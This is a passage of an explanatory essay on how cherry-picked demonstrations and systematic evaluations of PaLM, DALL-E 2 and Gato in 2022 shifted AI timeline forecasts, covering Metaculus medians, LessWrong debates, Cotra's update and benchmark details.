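# Selected demonstrations and systematic tests as reasons to change AI timelines

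## The spring 2022 announcements and the forecasts that moved

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of general ability. Forecasters disagree about which level matters. Some mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of a human mind. Others mean "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and others mean the first system to pass a fixed list of tests. A careful timeline is a probability distribution (for example, 15% by 2030 and 50% by 2040), though in conversation people mostly give a single median year. A timeline update is a change in the forecast in response to new evidence.

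Several well-known updates to AI timelines followed three releases in April and May 2022: PaLM from Google, DALL-E 2 from OpenAI and Gato from DeepMind. Much of what the public saw of these systems was curated demonstrations, outputs published after someone had chosen the prompts, the outputs or both. In a systematic evaluation, testers fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule before they see any results, and they count the failures. A curated demonstration omits the per-sample success rate, which is the share of all outputs that meet the request. Suppose an image generator draws what the user asked for in three attempts out of ten. Someone who posts only the three good pictures has posted nothing false, but viewers cannot tell this generator from one that succeeds nine times in ten.

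### PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato

Google Research announced the Pathways Language Model (PaLM) on 4 April 2022. PaLM is a neural network that continues a text. It has 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) published many benchmark scores and a handful of examples. The example that became famous was PaLM's explanation of a joke about a whale, which the model produced after two worked examples in the prompt. Narang and Chowdhery wrote that PaLM could explain "novel jokes not found on the web".

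DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into an image, came two days later, on 6 April. Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, covered it for *Fortune* with a picture of a corgi on a beach. The image most people remember is an astronaut riding a horse, which headed Axios' *This new AI can create realistic images from your text commands* (2022). Axios also reported that DALL-E 2 struggled to draw a cat with eight legs, or a big mouse chasing a small lion. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company first opened the system to a limited number of trusted users and launched the wider beta only in July, so for three months most outsiders couldn't test it themselves and judged it by pictures that other people had picked.

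The third release, on 12 May, was Gato. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes a single network, with one set of weights, that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Gato learned mostly by imitating records of other agents' behaviour, and it also trained on text and images. With 1.2 billion parameters, it was about 450 times smaller than PaLM. The paper lists 604 tasks, and on more than 450 of them Gato reached at least half the score of the expert it had imitated. People repeated these figures, while no single Gato output became famous the way the astronaut did.

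### The Metaculus median in April

The most visible forecast to move was for the date of the first "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that lets anyone enter predictions and combines them into a community median. To qualify, a single system has to do several different kinds of task and explain how it works; a collection of separate programs does not count. The Decoder gives as examples the maths section of the SAT (the American college entrance test), read from a picture and without explicit training, and all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

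Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April that the Metaculus median for AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036, and guessed that recent papers were the cause. By 18 April the median was 2033. Scott Alexander noted the change in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) and pointed to DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, a paper which argued that labs had been training their models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power. Chinchilla was a different kind of evidence from a joke or a picture, because people could see why more efficient training might bring the date forward without being impressed by a model's output.

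Alexander doubted that the news justified such a large change in the forecast, which had halved the remaining time. He did not think the new systems were bigger steps than the original DALL-E or GPT-3, and he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the past decade. He also worried about an information cascade, in which people change their forecasts because others have. Many AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its best-known writers, had posted there at the start of April that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. Alexander thought the post had said little new about timelines but had affected people strongly.

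The data are consistent with his suspicion. Readers of Leong's note pointed out that the same median had been 2032 in August 2020 and had risen to 2047 by October 2021, so the April drop mostly returned it to its earlier level. They also noted that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If the newcomers already held shorter timelines, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Metaculus also gives recent predictions extra weight. According to one account from the time, a question with *n* forecasters shifts substantially after about √*n* new predictions. For 298 forecasters that is about 18, which a single busy thread could supply.

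Ryan Carey raised a separate problem in reply to Leong, writing that the four tasks on the list were already close to solved and that a system that did all four would still fall well short of automating human work. On that view, even a well-founded drop in the median forecast for the list is only a partial reason to expect AGI sooner.

One other Metaculus question covers the period of both the April announcements and Gato. In July 2020, Metaculus (2020) asked its users to predict the date for AGI that its top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. The question closed on 26 April 2022, after PaLM and DALL-E 2 but before Gato, with a community median of May 2035. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030, about five years earlier. Gato may explain some of the gap, but some of the 81 people who forecast on the question had perhaps not revisited it for months, so the median might not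 have fully reflected even the April announcements.

### A list of papers as the reason

In April 2022, an anonymous LessWrong post, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, put the chance above 30% that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away, citing "the past week's worth of papers". ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk.) The list of sources, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), had four entries: the PaLM announcement, the DALL-E 2 page and two Twitter threads. The author cited no scores or specific examples from them, and went straight from the list to claiming that, with moderate further work, someone could soon build a system capable of long-term decisions.

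When a commenter objected that the post did not justify its numbers, the author agreed and said the post was meant to coordinate people who already believed them. On 10 April the author retracted the call for an alarm but kept the probability. Another commenter suggested that announcements cluster before big conferences, which would make a crowded week less informative than it seems. Nobody in the thread found a conference deadline that clearly matched the timing, although submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, were opening that week.

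A machine learning practitioner in the same thread had come to short timelines more gradually. About fifteen years earlier, they expected AGI in 60 to 90 years. AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program) brought that down to 40 to 60 years, and GPT-2 to 15 to 30. By April 2022 their estimate was 2 to 15 years, with 80% confidence, because of the repeated success of scaling, the money going into computing and further knowledge of the field. The commenter wrote that the April news reinforced this belief but did not surprise them. Someone who already expects this kind of progress has little reason to change their forecast when a model explains a joke well.

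### Gato and the single-system clause

Gato gave some forecasters a more specific reason to change their timelines. One forecaster on the weakly general AI question had predicted 2034 when the community predicted 2042, and moved to 2026 after the Gato news. This forecaster's main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in a single system. If the field never found that combination exciting, the date would come long after the technology was ready. Gato removed this doubt because it handled both.

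This reasoning depends on the wording of the question and doesn't require an impressive sample or a high score. It is a good reason to update on that question, because once a leading lab has put language and games into one network, forecasters can no longer expect a delay on the grounds that nobody will try. It is a much weaker reason to change a forecast of AGI in any richer sense, because the doubt that Gato settled was about researchers' interests. Gato also may not account for all eight years of the change, since the forecaster admitted to deferring somewhat to the community, whose own median had fallen by years from 2042.

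Others saw Gato itself as a milestone. In the LessWrong thread on *A Generalist Agent*, one reader cited the figure of 450 tasks out of 604 and asked whether it would be fair to call the system AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI timelines, answered: "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI." A couple of days later, the exchange prompted someone at a student workshop on timelines to write a longer LessWrong post in a hurry. The post treated Gato as already being a weak form of AGI.

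The workshop author gave three reasons. Gato was tiny by the standards of the day, and DeepMind had kept it small only so that it could control a robot arm in real time, so much larger versions seemed feasible. Nobody had tuned the architecture much for the job. And after a little extra training on a new task, Gato matched specialist systems, even at stacking real blocks. These reasons rest on measurements, or at least on facts about the design, but the label "AGI" depends on the author's definition. The author defined subhuman AGI as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level modestly below that of a typical person, and conceded in a footnote that this was a bit of an abuse of the term. Performing a long list of tasks is most of what that definition requires.

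Some commenters objected that Gato could not plan, meaning it could not simulate what would happen if it acted differently and learn from that. Others replied that a larger network of the same kind might learn to. One participant in the *A Generalist Agent* thread expected steady gains as DeepMind scaled Gato up, but thought the demonstrations would supply most of the intelligence, since every new skill required records of somebody or something already doing it well. If a larger Gato learns jobs that nobody has shown it, the people who called Gato a milestone were right, but if it needs demonstrations of each one, the count of 604 tasks reflected how much data DeepMind had collected.

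Another machine learning researcher was "thoroughly underwhelmed". This commenter granted that the agents Gato imitated were impressive, but putting them all into one network seemed to add nothing, and the paper's tests of whether training on some tasks helped with others had mostly negative results. The same commenter noted that the "expert" in the block-stacking result was a weaker comparison than it sounded, because it had never trained on the objects in the test. A participant on the alarmed side agreed that Gato was about what past progress had suggested, but thought that the right time to worry had been earlier and that what changed in May was the appearance of a paper with a sufficiently attractive title and abstract. If so, the shortened timelines of May 2022 were partly overdue corrections, prompted by the attention the paper drew.

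### Cotra's two-year account

Ajeya Cotra published the most detailed public explanation on 3 August. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" had estimated, by analogy with the human brain, how much computing power transformative AI would need. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She now put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

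She also worked out how strong the update was. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%, which raised the odds from about 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to about 0.54 (0.35/0.65), a factor of about 3. In her reading, everything she had seen and thought through since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. An equally strong update in April would have required as much evidence from a single week as she had found in two years.

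Cotra listed seven reasons for shortening her timelines, roughly in order of importance. None of them was the whale joke, the astronaut or Gato's task list. The first was that she had changed her mind about what AI would have to do. She had pictured a system able to do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research, but by 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of machine learning research and engineering. For example, if the field needs ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers and engineers then speed it up tenfold, the ten years become one. This reason didn't require any AI system to have improved. It brings the date forward somewhat as a generous question wording does, but Cotra also argued that meeting the lower bar would still bring about the same transformation.

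Further down the list, she includes her view that AI might not need slow, expensive training in how to learn new skills, and an almost tenfold correction to her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The sixth item is that progress on "some not-cherry-picked benchmarks" was faster than forecasters had predicted. Her wording suggests that she was thinking about selection. She took the faster progress as a reason for shorter timelines but was unsure how much shorter, since she had not followed individual advances closely.

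Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to move too little. But most of her friends took short timelines for granted, and for two years she had heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. She expected her figures to be volatile, and one reader showed that they were rough. With 50% by 2040, they imply almost 4% a year from 2036 to 2040, then a sudden fall to 1% a year. Opinion has since moved further in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the 2020 report, describes the report's original date in the 2050s as no longer plausible and puts the current range of discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. This supports shortening timelines in 2022, but doesn't show that a joke or a picture was a good reason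 to do so.

### "The game is over"

Two days after the Gato release, Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher, replied on Twitter to an opinion piece in The Next Web that doubted such work would lead to AGI: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He thought the remaining task was to make the models bigger, safer and faster, with better memory and more kinds of data. B&T, an Australian trade magazine, reported that he also admitted how much work was still to be done. MIT Technology Review's *The Hype Around DeepMind’s New AI Model Misses What’s Actually Cool About* (2022) pointed out that de Freitas had co-written the Gato paper, and described some researchers as having "gotten a bit carried away". He was extrapolating from Gato and similar models, and no test result in the paper establishes that scale is all that was missing.

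Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, responded in June with *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* in Scientific American. He argued that human-level AI was probably still decades off because the field remained stuck on two old problems, achieving reliability and coping with unusual circumstances. He cited errors made by the celebrated systems themselves. Of Gato's top three captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher, one was correct and two mentioned players who were not in the picture. DALL-E 2 could not tell a red cube on top of a blue one from a blue cube on top of a red one. When Google researchers asked Imagen, the company's new image generator, for a horse riding an astronaut, it produced astronauts riding horses.

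Marcus thought this was "demoware", the software industry's word for a product that looks good in a demonstration but may not be good enough for real use. He wrote that companies had taken to publishing by press release, had no incentive to play fair, and left the failures in the fine print. His point about incentives is serious and would hold even if every published example were genuine. His charge of concealment is weaker. Axios had reported the mouse and the lion under a separate heading in the week of the DALL-E 2 announcement, and the Gato paper did go through peer review, though it appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* only in November, six months after the headlines.

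Marcus chose his examples of failure, just as the companies chose their examples of success. A picture of an astronaut on a horse shows that DALL-E 2 could produce one, and a botched pair of cubes shows that it could fail, but neither shows how often. The closest the article comes to a rate is one correct caption out of three for a single photograph. His examples are stronger evidence against the broadest claims, such as the idea that these systems could draw anything a user described, because one clear exception refutes a claim of that kind. They are little help in judging whether DALL-E 2 got such scenes right one time in ten or nine times in ten, which a forecaster deciding between 2036 and 2042 would have wanted to know.

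The 2022 dispute left two questions open. The first is how much forecasters should have discounted the examples, given who chose them, how many failures went uncounted and how close together the announcements came. The second is whether outside tests that counted failures confirmed that the systems could explain jokes, draw unfamiliar scenes and do many tasks with one network.

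## What the three releases showed and what they measured

All three developers published measurements alongside their demonstrations in the spring of 2022, and OpenAI and DeepMind also published outputs that nobody had hand-picked. But most of the measurements covered something other than what had excited people, which makes them harder for forecasters to use. OpenAI's judges compared pictures of everyday scenes, while the public was looking at a picture of an astronaut on a horse. Google scored PaLM on school maths and dozens of language tasks but announced no score for explaining jokes. With Gato, the number of tasks was itself the headline, so the argument is about what counts as a task and what counts as doing it well.

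### DALL-E 2's gallery and its scores

DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI network that turns captions and pictures into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption have similar lists. Given a caption, one network (the "prior") produces the embedding of a picture that would suit it. A second network (the "decoder") starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a small picture with roughly that content appears. Two more networks enlarge the picture to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Because the starting noise is random, the same caption gives a different picture each time, and anyone preparing a gallery can choose among them.

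*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) opens its account of the system with nine pictures labelled "Selected", including one of a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. According to the label, the pictures come from a production version of the model. OpenAI had modified that version's architecture and trained it for longer, on a larger set of images filtered for aesthetic quality and safety. The main comparisons with earlier systems used a different version. Their scores may well understate what the production version could do, but the paper does not compare the two.

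Ramesh and colleagues also printed outputs that they had not selected. An appendix has grids of random samples from the production model for three of the nine gallery prompts, including the teddy bear, and another figure has random samples for ordinary captions. A reader could use a grid to estimate how often the model managed a teddy bear on a skateboard. But OpenAI chose the three prompts, and a high success rate on a gallery prompt is weak evidence of how the model would do on prompts outside the gallery.

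DALL-E 2 also does some selection automatically when its prior generates two candidate embeddings for each caption and keeps the one that fits better. This happens for every user, so it is part of what DALL-E 2 can do, unlike a choice that an employee makes afterwards.

For the main measurements, Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE, which OpenAI had described in December 2021. Judges saw one picture from each system and picked the more photorealistic one. In a separate test, they picked the one that better matched the caption. To judge diversity, they saw a grid of sixteen pictures from each system, all made from the same caption, and picked the more varied grid. They could also answer that they were not sure. The captions came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions.

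DALL-E 2 won 48.9% of the comparisons with the system it followed on photorealism, 45.3% on caption match and 70.5% on diversity, each with a margin of error of about three percentage points. It clearly improved on diversity and tied on photorealism. It was slightly worse at drawing what the caption described, since even the top of the error range for caption match is below 50%.

That gain in diversity could have been an artefact of the settings. Both systems have a "guidance scale", and raising it makes pictures look better and fit the caption more closely but also makes them more alike. OpenAI had tuned both systems for photorealism. To check, Ramesh and colleagues ran GLIDE at several lower guidance scales. At one of them, GLIDE came very close to DALL-E 2 on photorealism and caption match, but its pictures were still less varied, so DALL-E 2's advantage in diversity seems to be real.

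The paper also reports the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which needs no human judges. Researchers generate a large set of pictures and pass them, along with a set of real photographs, through a trained image-recognition network. They then compare the network's internal numbers for the two sets. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of those numbers for the real and the generated pictures, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariances (how the numbers vary, separately and together), then

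FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same averages and the same spread. DALL-E 2 scored 10.39 and GLIDE 12.24. FID penalises a system whose pictures are too alike, which fits what the judges found. It takes no account of which picture belongs to which caption, however. If someone shuffled all the captions after the pictures were finished, the score would stay the same.

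These figures don't measure the ability that made DALL-E 2 famous, which was combining things that do not normally go together, because captions of everyday photographs rarely describe anything like a dolphin in an astronaut suit. OpenAI came closer with a test in which GPT-3 wrote 512 "artistic" captions and DALL-E 2 and GLIDE drew four pictures for each. But a program then scored the pictures on how attractive it predicted people would find them, regardless of whether they showed what the caption described. Outsiders began measuring the success rate on unusual requests only once they had access.

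The paper does report failures on requests of this kind. One figure shows attempts at "a red cube on top of a blue cube", the example that Marcus used two months later. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that DALL-E 2 struggled with it more than GLIDE did. They suggest that a CLIP embedding records the objects and colours in a scene but not which colour belongs to which object. If so, the problem came from the same design choice that had improved diversity. Other figures show signs on which the model failed to spell "deep learning", and photographs with little detail of Times Square, which was also the setting of the teddy bear image in the gallery.

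The paper gives no rates for either the failures or the successes. Still, a forecaster who read to the end of it in April would have known that DALL-E 2 had particular trouble tracking which property belongs to which object. That is arguably more informative for a forecast of general AI than the quality of the lighting, because tracking such facts matters in many tasks besides drawing.

### What GLIDE had already shown

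Anyone who had followed GLIDE had less to learn from DALL-E 2 than the headlines suggested. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) reported that judges preferred its pictures to those of the original DALL-E 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% for caption match. The comparison gave the original DALL-E an advantage, because CLIP selected the best-fitting picture from many that DALL-E drew for each caption (256 for the examples printed in the paper), while GLIDE's pictures were not selected this way.

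Nichol and colleagues also ran the comparison without this automatic selection, and judges then preferred GLIDE 84% of the time for photorealism and 80% for caption match. Choosing the pictures that CLIP scored as best matching the caption therefore raised DALL-E's share of wins on caption match from 20% to 31%. It did not raise DALL-E's share for photorealism, which went from 16% to 13%. A person who picks pictures for a gallery can select for many qualities at once, so a gallery may make a system look better in more ways than CLIP's choices did for DALL-E.

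Measured by FID, most of the progress also came in December. The original DALL-E scored about 28, GLIDE 12.24 and DALL-E 2 10.39, so about nine tenths of the improvement came with GLIDE. That fraction is only a rough guide, because a point of FID is not a fixed amount of ability, but the results of the human comparisons were similar. GLIDE easily beat the original DALL-E, and DALL-E 2 roughly tied with GLIDE on everything except variety.

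DALL-E 2 is also closely based on GLIDE. Its decoder is a 3.5-billion-parameter network with GLIDE's architecture, to which OpenAI added the CLIP embeddings and the prior. Compared with GLIDE, the April release offered more varied pictures, sixteen times as many pixels, and new ways to produce variations on an existing picture or blend two pictures. These improvements are good reasons to expect better image software soon, but it is harder to see why they should bring general AI several years closer.

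Nichol and colleagues had already shown GLIDE failing on two prompts that Axios later reported as problems for DALL-E 2, an eight-legged cat and a mouse hunting a lion. They also showed it failing on a car with triangular wheels and a bicycle that ran on tracks. The researchers thank a colleague, Mikhail Pavlov, for finding difficult prompts, so OpenAI had searched for its examples of failure as well as its examples of success. The opening gallery of the GLIDE paper, like that of the DALL-E 2 paper, is labeled "Selected" and refers readers to grids of random samples.

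Few outsiders can have learned much about GLIDE by using it, because OpenAI did not release the full model. The paper gives no count of outsiders who had access to it. OpenAI instead released a version with 300 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full size, trained on images filtered to remove people, violence and hate symbols. In the company's tests, this version produced no recognisable images of humans. It was also much worse than the full model at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator.

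Anyone who had judged the field by the public version of GLIDE would have seen an enormous jump in April, and it was reasonable for them to revise their view of image generation. Most of that revision was overdue, because the evidence for it had been in a paper since December. A forecaster who had read and believed that paper would have needed only a small update. One who had distrusted its selected pictures had some reason to trust them more after a second release, though not much more while most outsiders still couldn't test the system.

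### Counting Gato's 604 tasks

DeepMind was unusually clear about which of Gato's examples it had chosen. *A Generalist Agent* prints the first three captions that Gato produced for each of the first ten photographs in a set kept out of training, "without cherry-picking". The dialogues, however, are "hand-picked", and DeepMind warns in a note beneath them that Gato's replies are often superficial or factually incorrect.

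The baseball pitcher in Marcus's article is one of those ten photographs. Marcus could point to two bad captions out of three because DeepMind had printed all three. The rest of the figure is similarly uneven. For one photograph, Gato's captions describe a group of people beside a big horse, a single tan horse lying on the ground, and two horses on their sides, which can't all be right. DeepMind did not score the captions, but a reader could quickly get a rough error rate from the thirty in the figure, which isn't possible with the dialogues.

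Both are a small part of what the paper reports. Its main result is the one people repeated, that Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. To obtain it, DeepMind ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task (a game to play, a body to move or a world to navigate) and averaged the results. It then put each average on a scale on which a policy that acts at random gets 0% and the expert gets 100%:

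score = 100 × (Gato − random) / (expert − random)

If random play earns 10 points in a game and the expert earns 110, Gato needs an average of 60 points to score 50%. That score doesn't mean that Gato succeeds half the time, or that it is half as good as a person, since the expert was normally another program whose recorded behaviour Gato had learned to imitate. In each Atari game, the expert was an agent that DeepMind had trained on that game alone. For about half of all the tasks, though, it was either one agent trained on several tasks together or a bot that came with the test and had access to extra information. DeepMind set the expert's score at the best average this program sustained over a long run of recorded attempts, which is a fairly demanding standard.

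The 450 tasks are better counted out of 595 than 604. The paper's list of training data has 596 control tasks and 8 collections of text and images, which have no expert score and so could not have counted towards the 450. One of the control tasks is stacking blocks with the real robot, which DeepMind tested separately. Counting only the 595 simulated tasks raises Gato's share slightly, from 75% to 76%.

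How the tasks are counted matters more. Of the 596 control tasks, 254 come from DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person, three-dimensional worlds. Most of its levels are handcrafted, and their maps stay almost the same between attempts apart from wall colours and lighting, so an agent that has imitated recordings of a level has already seen nearly the same place. Another 110 tasks come from four versions of a single suite of simulated bodies: one with precise measurements as input, one with camera images as input, one with the physics changed a little, and one with the physics changed a lot. A further 38 are variants of three simulated walkers and hoppers with different limbs attached.

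The paper gives average scores for twelve domains, which together contain 542 tasks. Gato averaged 93% of the expert's score on BabyAI (following written instructions in a grid world), 91% on DeepMind Lab and 87% on Meta-World (a simulated robot arm). It averaged 31% on the main set of Atari games and 26% on the simulated bodies with camera images. The overall average is about 76% if every task counts equally, but about 65% if every domain does, because DeepMind Lab's many tasks no longer dominate the result. Either average is defensible, but the second is closer to what people usually mean by generality, which is competence across different kinds of problem.

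Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of the 51 Atari games in the main set, and scored more than twice the human average in 11 of them. DeepMind also trained a network of the same size on those games alone, and it beat the human average in 44. In the other seven, the agents that supplied the training data were themselves below human level. DeepMind took the gap between the two networks as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. That is plausible, since it had tested networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the largest did best for the same amount of data. But this trend covers only three sizes and only tasks from the training data, so it is weak evidence that scale was all that remained.

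### Blocks, new tasks and the weak expert

The block-stacking test comes closest to what a forecaster would want from a demonstration. A robot arm has twenty seconds to put a red block on a blue one while ignoring a green one. DeepMind kept five sets of odd block shapes out of the training data, then ran Gato 200 times with each set on the real robot. Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts with the first set, 50.5% with the third and 66.5% with the fifth. An earlier system trained only to stack blocks succeeded in 23%, 39.3% and 66%.

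These success rates count failed attempts too, and they give a different impression from a video of a robot stacking blocks. With the first set of shapes, the arm failed about three times in four. The result does support DeepMind's main claim that one network could do many jobs and still perform about as well as a comparable specialist on this one, though the specialist wasn't very reliable either.

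DeepMind also tested whether Gato could learn entirely new tasks, and the results were much weaker. It excluded four tasks from training: swinging up a pole on a cart, a simulated assembly job, collecting apples in the right order, and Atari boxing. Ideally, Gato would have learned each one from a demonstration in its prompt. But its context (the amount of recent material it can take into account) was only 1,024 tokens, and a single image can use more than a hundred, so a useful demonstration did not fit. DeepMind instead fine-tuned the network, training it further on between one and a thousand recorded episodes of the new task. To save computing power, it used the 364-million-parameter version.

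On the pole and the assembly job, training on all the data gave the best starting point, somewhat better than training on tasks of the same family. Training on text and images alone did not help with the pole and made the assembly results worse. For the apples, earlier training on DeepMind Lab was enough for a near-maximum score, and the other control data added nothing visible. Text and images did help there, possibly because the simulated scenes look fairly natural. On boxing, DeepMind saw no benefit from any earlier training, and a network that started from scratch seemed to do better than all the others. The paper's explanation is that boxing looks very different from everything else in the data.

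Four tasks are a small sample, and DeepMind also selected among its measurements. It tested each network every 100 steps during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, smoothed the results and reported the highest point. Picking the best of about a hundred overlapping readings raises every score a little, but it probably doesn't change the ranking much, since DeepMind treated all the networks alike.

After further training on ten recorded episodes of the robot handling the new shapes, Gato matched the "expert", and with 100 or 1,000 episodes it did better. The underwhelmed researcher on LessWrong had called this expert a weak comparison because it had never practised on the test shapes. The paper's own chart supports the objection, since it includes a second line, which DeepMind called the upper bound, for a system trained on 35,000 episodes with the test shapes. Matching the "expert" is therefore a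 less impressive result than the word suggests.

A more impressive result came from a new task, stacking a blue block on a green one. Gato's earlier stacking data had only shown red going on blue. DeepMind recorded 500 demonstrations of the new task in less than three hours and fine-tuned Gato on them, along with some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200. The earlier training clearly helped a great deal, but the other network lacked all of it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of Atari, captions and chat from that of earlier block stacking. In simulated tests reported in an appendix, the version of Gato trained only on stacking did best overall. DeepMind suggests there that Gato may not have been using what it had learned from text when it adapted to the robot.

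For someone who saw Gato as a step towards general AI, the most important part of the paper is its tests of whether learning some tasks helps a network learn others. People hoped that a network trained on hundreds of tasks would learn the next one more easily. In DeepMind's tests, related tasks helped, but unrelated ones usually made little difference or did harm. The networks were small, and only later systems could show whether larger ones would give a different result. In May 2022, the number of tasks Gato had learned was evidence that one network can store many skills, but there was little evidence that those skills combined into a more general ability.

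### PaLM's jokes and PaLM's scores

Of the three showcases, PaLM's gave outsiders the least evidence to judge. The announcement by Narang and Chowdhery describes PaLM's explanations as high quality, but the whale joke is the only joke it includes. The joke is a pun on "pod", which means both a group of whales and a cluster of the chips that Google uses to train AI.

The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it's great at analyzing them* (2022) quoted Google's technical paper as stating that its authors had written all the jokes they evaluated. This was a sensible precaution to make sure that PaLM could not have memorised an explanation from the web. According to the quoted passage, however, the jokes share "abstract premises" with existing ones, such as wordplay and reversed expectations. PaLM's training data certainly included other puns.

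The drawback of this precaution is that the people who wrote the test were also presenting the model and knew what sort of joke it was likely to handle. Nothing suggests that they cheated, but the jokes could have suited the model anyway. A writer who wants a clear example will tend to write a joke with one identifiable trick, and such jokes are probably the easiest to explain.

The Next Web and The Decoder both report that the researchers entered "Explain this joke" and marked where the joke began. Someone who set out to repeat the test on GPT-3 noted that Google had put the same two worked examples before every joke. These examples matter for how one describes the ability, because they show the model what a good explanation looks like and how long it should be, leaving it to work out the new joke.

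The answers are hard to mark because people can disagree about why a joke is funny. In a forum discussion of the jokes, readers disagreed about the point of one about reviewing an intern's code on the intern's last day. One thought the intern had saved up months of work and submitted it all at once, and another thought someone about to leave would have been careless. A fluent explanation from a model may look right simply because there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

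A forecaster would need to know how many jokes the authors wrote, how many of PaLM's explanations were wrong, whether the published explanations were first attempts, and who judged them to be of high quality. Neither the announcement nor the press accounts include this information, so they do not show whether PaLM explained nearly every joke the authors tried or only a minority. The announcement's claim that PaLM "can" provide such explanations would be true in either case.

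Google also published success rates in the same announcement. PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of maths problems for schoolchildren, after seeing eight worked examples. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on 7,500 such problems and combined with a calculator and a program for checking answers. Children aged nine to twelve average 60%. These figures are much less dramatic than the whale example. Reaching 58% without special training was a more notable advance than the three-point gain.

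Google also tested PaLM on BIG-bench, a new collection of more than 150 language tasks. It compared PaLM with two earlier models, Gopher and Chinchilla, on the 58 tasks with results for all three. Given five examples of each task, PaLM scored higher on average than the people who had attempted the same tasks. The Next Web described this as outperforming "average human intelligence", which is a broader claim than the result supports. A model's average over 58 tasks can be above the human average even if it does badly on some of them, and the tasks are not a sample of everything that human intelligence involves.

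The part of the BIG-bench result most relevant to timelines is how the score changed with model size. Narang and Chowdhery describe the relation as log-linear, meaning that each time the model grew by the same factor, its score rose by about the same amount. Since the line had not levelled off at 540 billion parameters, they concluded that larger models would probably score higher. This trend is evidence about future progress of a kind that a single joke cannot provide. The log-linear relation also means that steady gains require each model to be several times larger than the last, and PaLM had already used 6,144 chips.

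The announcement also illustrates BIG-bench with examples, such as guessing a film from a row of emoji, but it gives no separate score for explaining humour. Although Google had published dozens of results with known error rates, The Next Web based its remark about timelines on PaLM's joke explanations, for which Google gave no error rate. The article suggested that AGI might arrive sooner than expected if PaLM also learned to create jokes.

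### The three releases side by side

| | DALL-E 2 | Gato | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer selected | Nine gallery pictures and the prompts for them | The dialogues; the mix of tasks | The whale joke and other examples in the announcement |
| What it disclosed about selection | Gallery labelled "Selected"; random samples for three of the nine prompts | Dialogues labelled "hand-picked"; captions printed "without cherry-picking" | The authors wrote the jokes; the announcement does not state how many they tried |
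| What it measured | Against GLIDE: 48.9% of wins on photorealism, 45.3% on caption match, 70.5% on diversity; FID of 10.39 against 12.24 | At least half the expert's score on over 450 simulated tasks; human level or better in 23 of 51 Atari games; success rates on a real robot | Above the human average on 58 BIG-bench tasks; 58% on school maths problems |
| Which error rate was missing | How often a picture shows what an unusual caption describes | How often captions and replies are wrong; how often it fails at an entirely new task without further training | How often an explanation of a new joke is wrong |

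## How much a selected example should move a forecast

DALL-E 2's gallery and PaLM's whale joke were evidence even though they came without error rates. How far such evidence should move a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it is under one hypothesis than another. A forecaster multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get their new odds. If two hypotheses seemed equally likely and the evidence is four times as probable under one of them, the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of that hypothesis, or a probability of 80%.

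A curated demonstration shows that the developer had at least one result this good to publish. A developer can be very likely to have such a result even if the system usually fails.

### The best of ten attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that someone who makes *n* attempts has at least one success to show is

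1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

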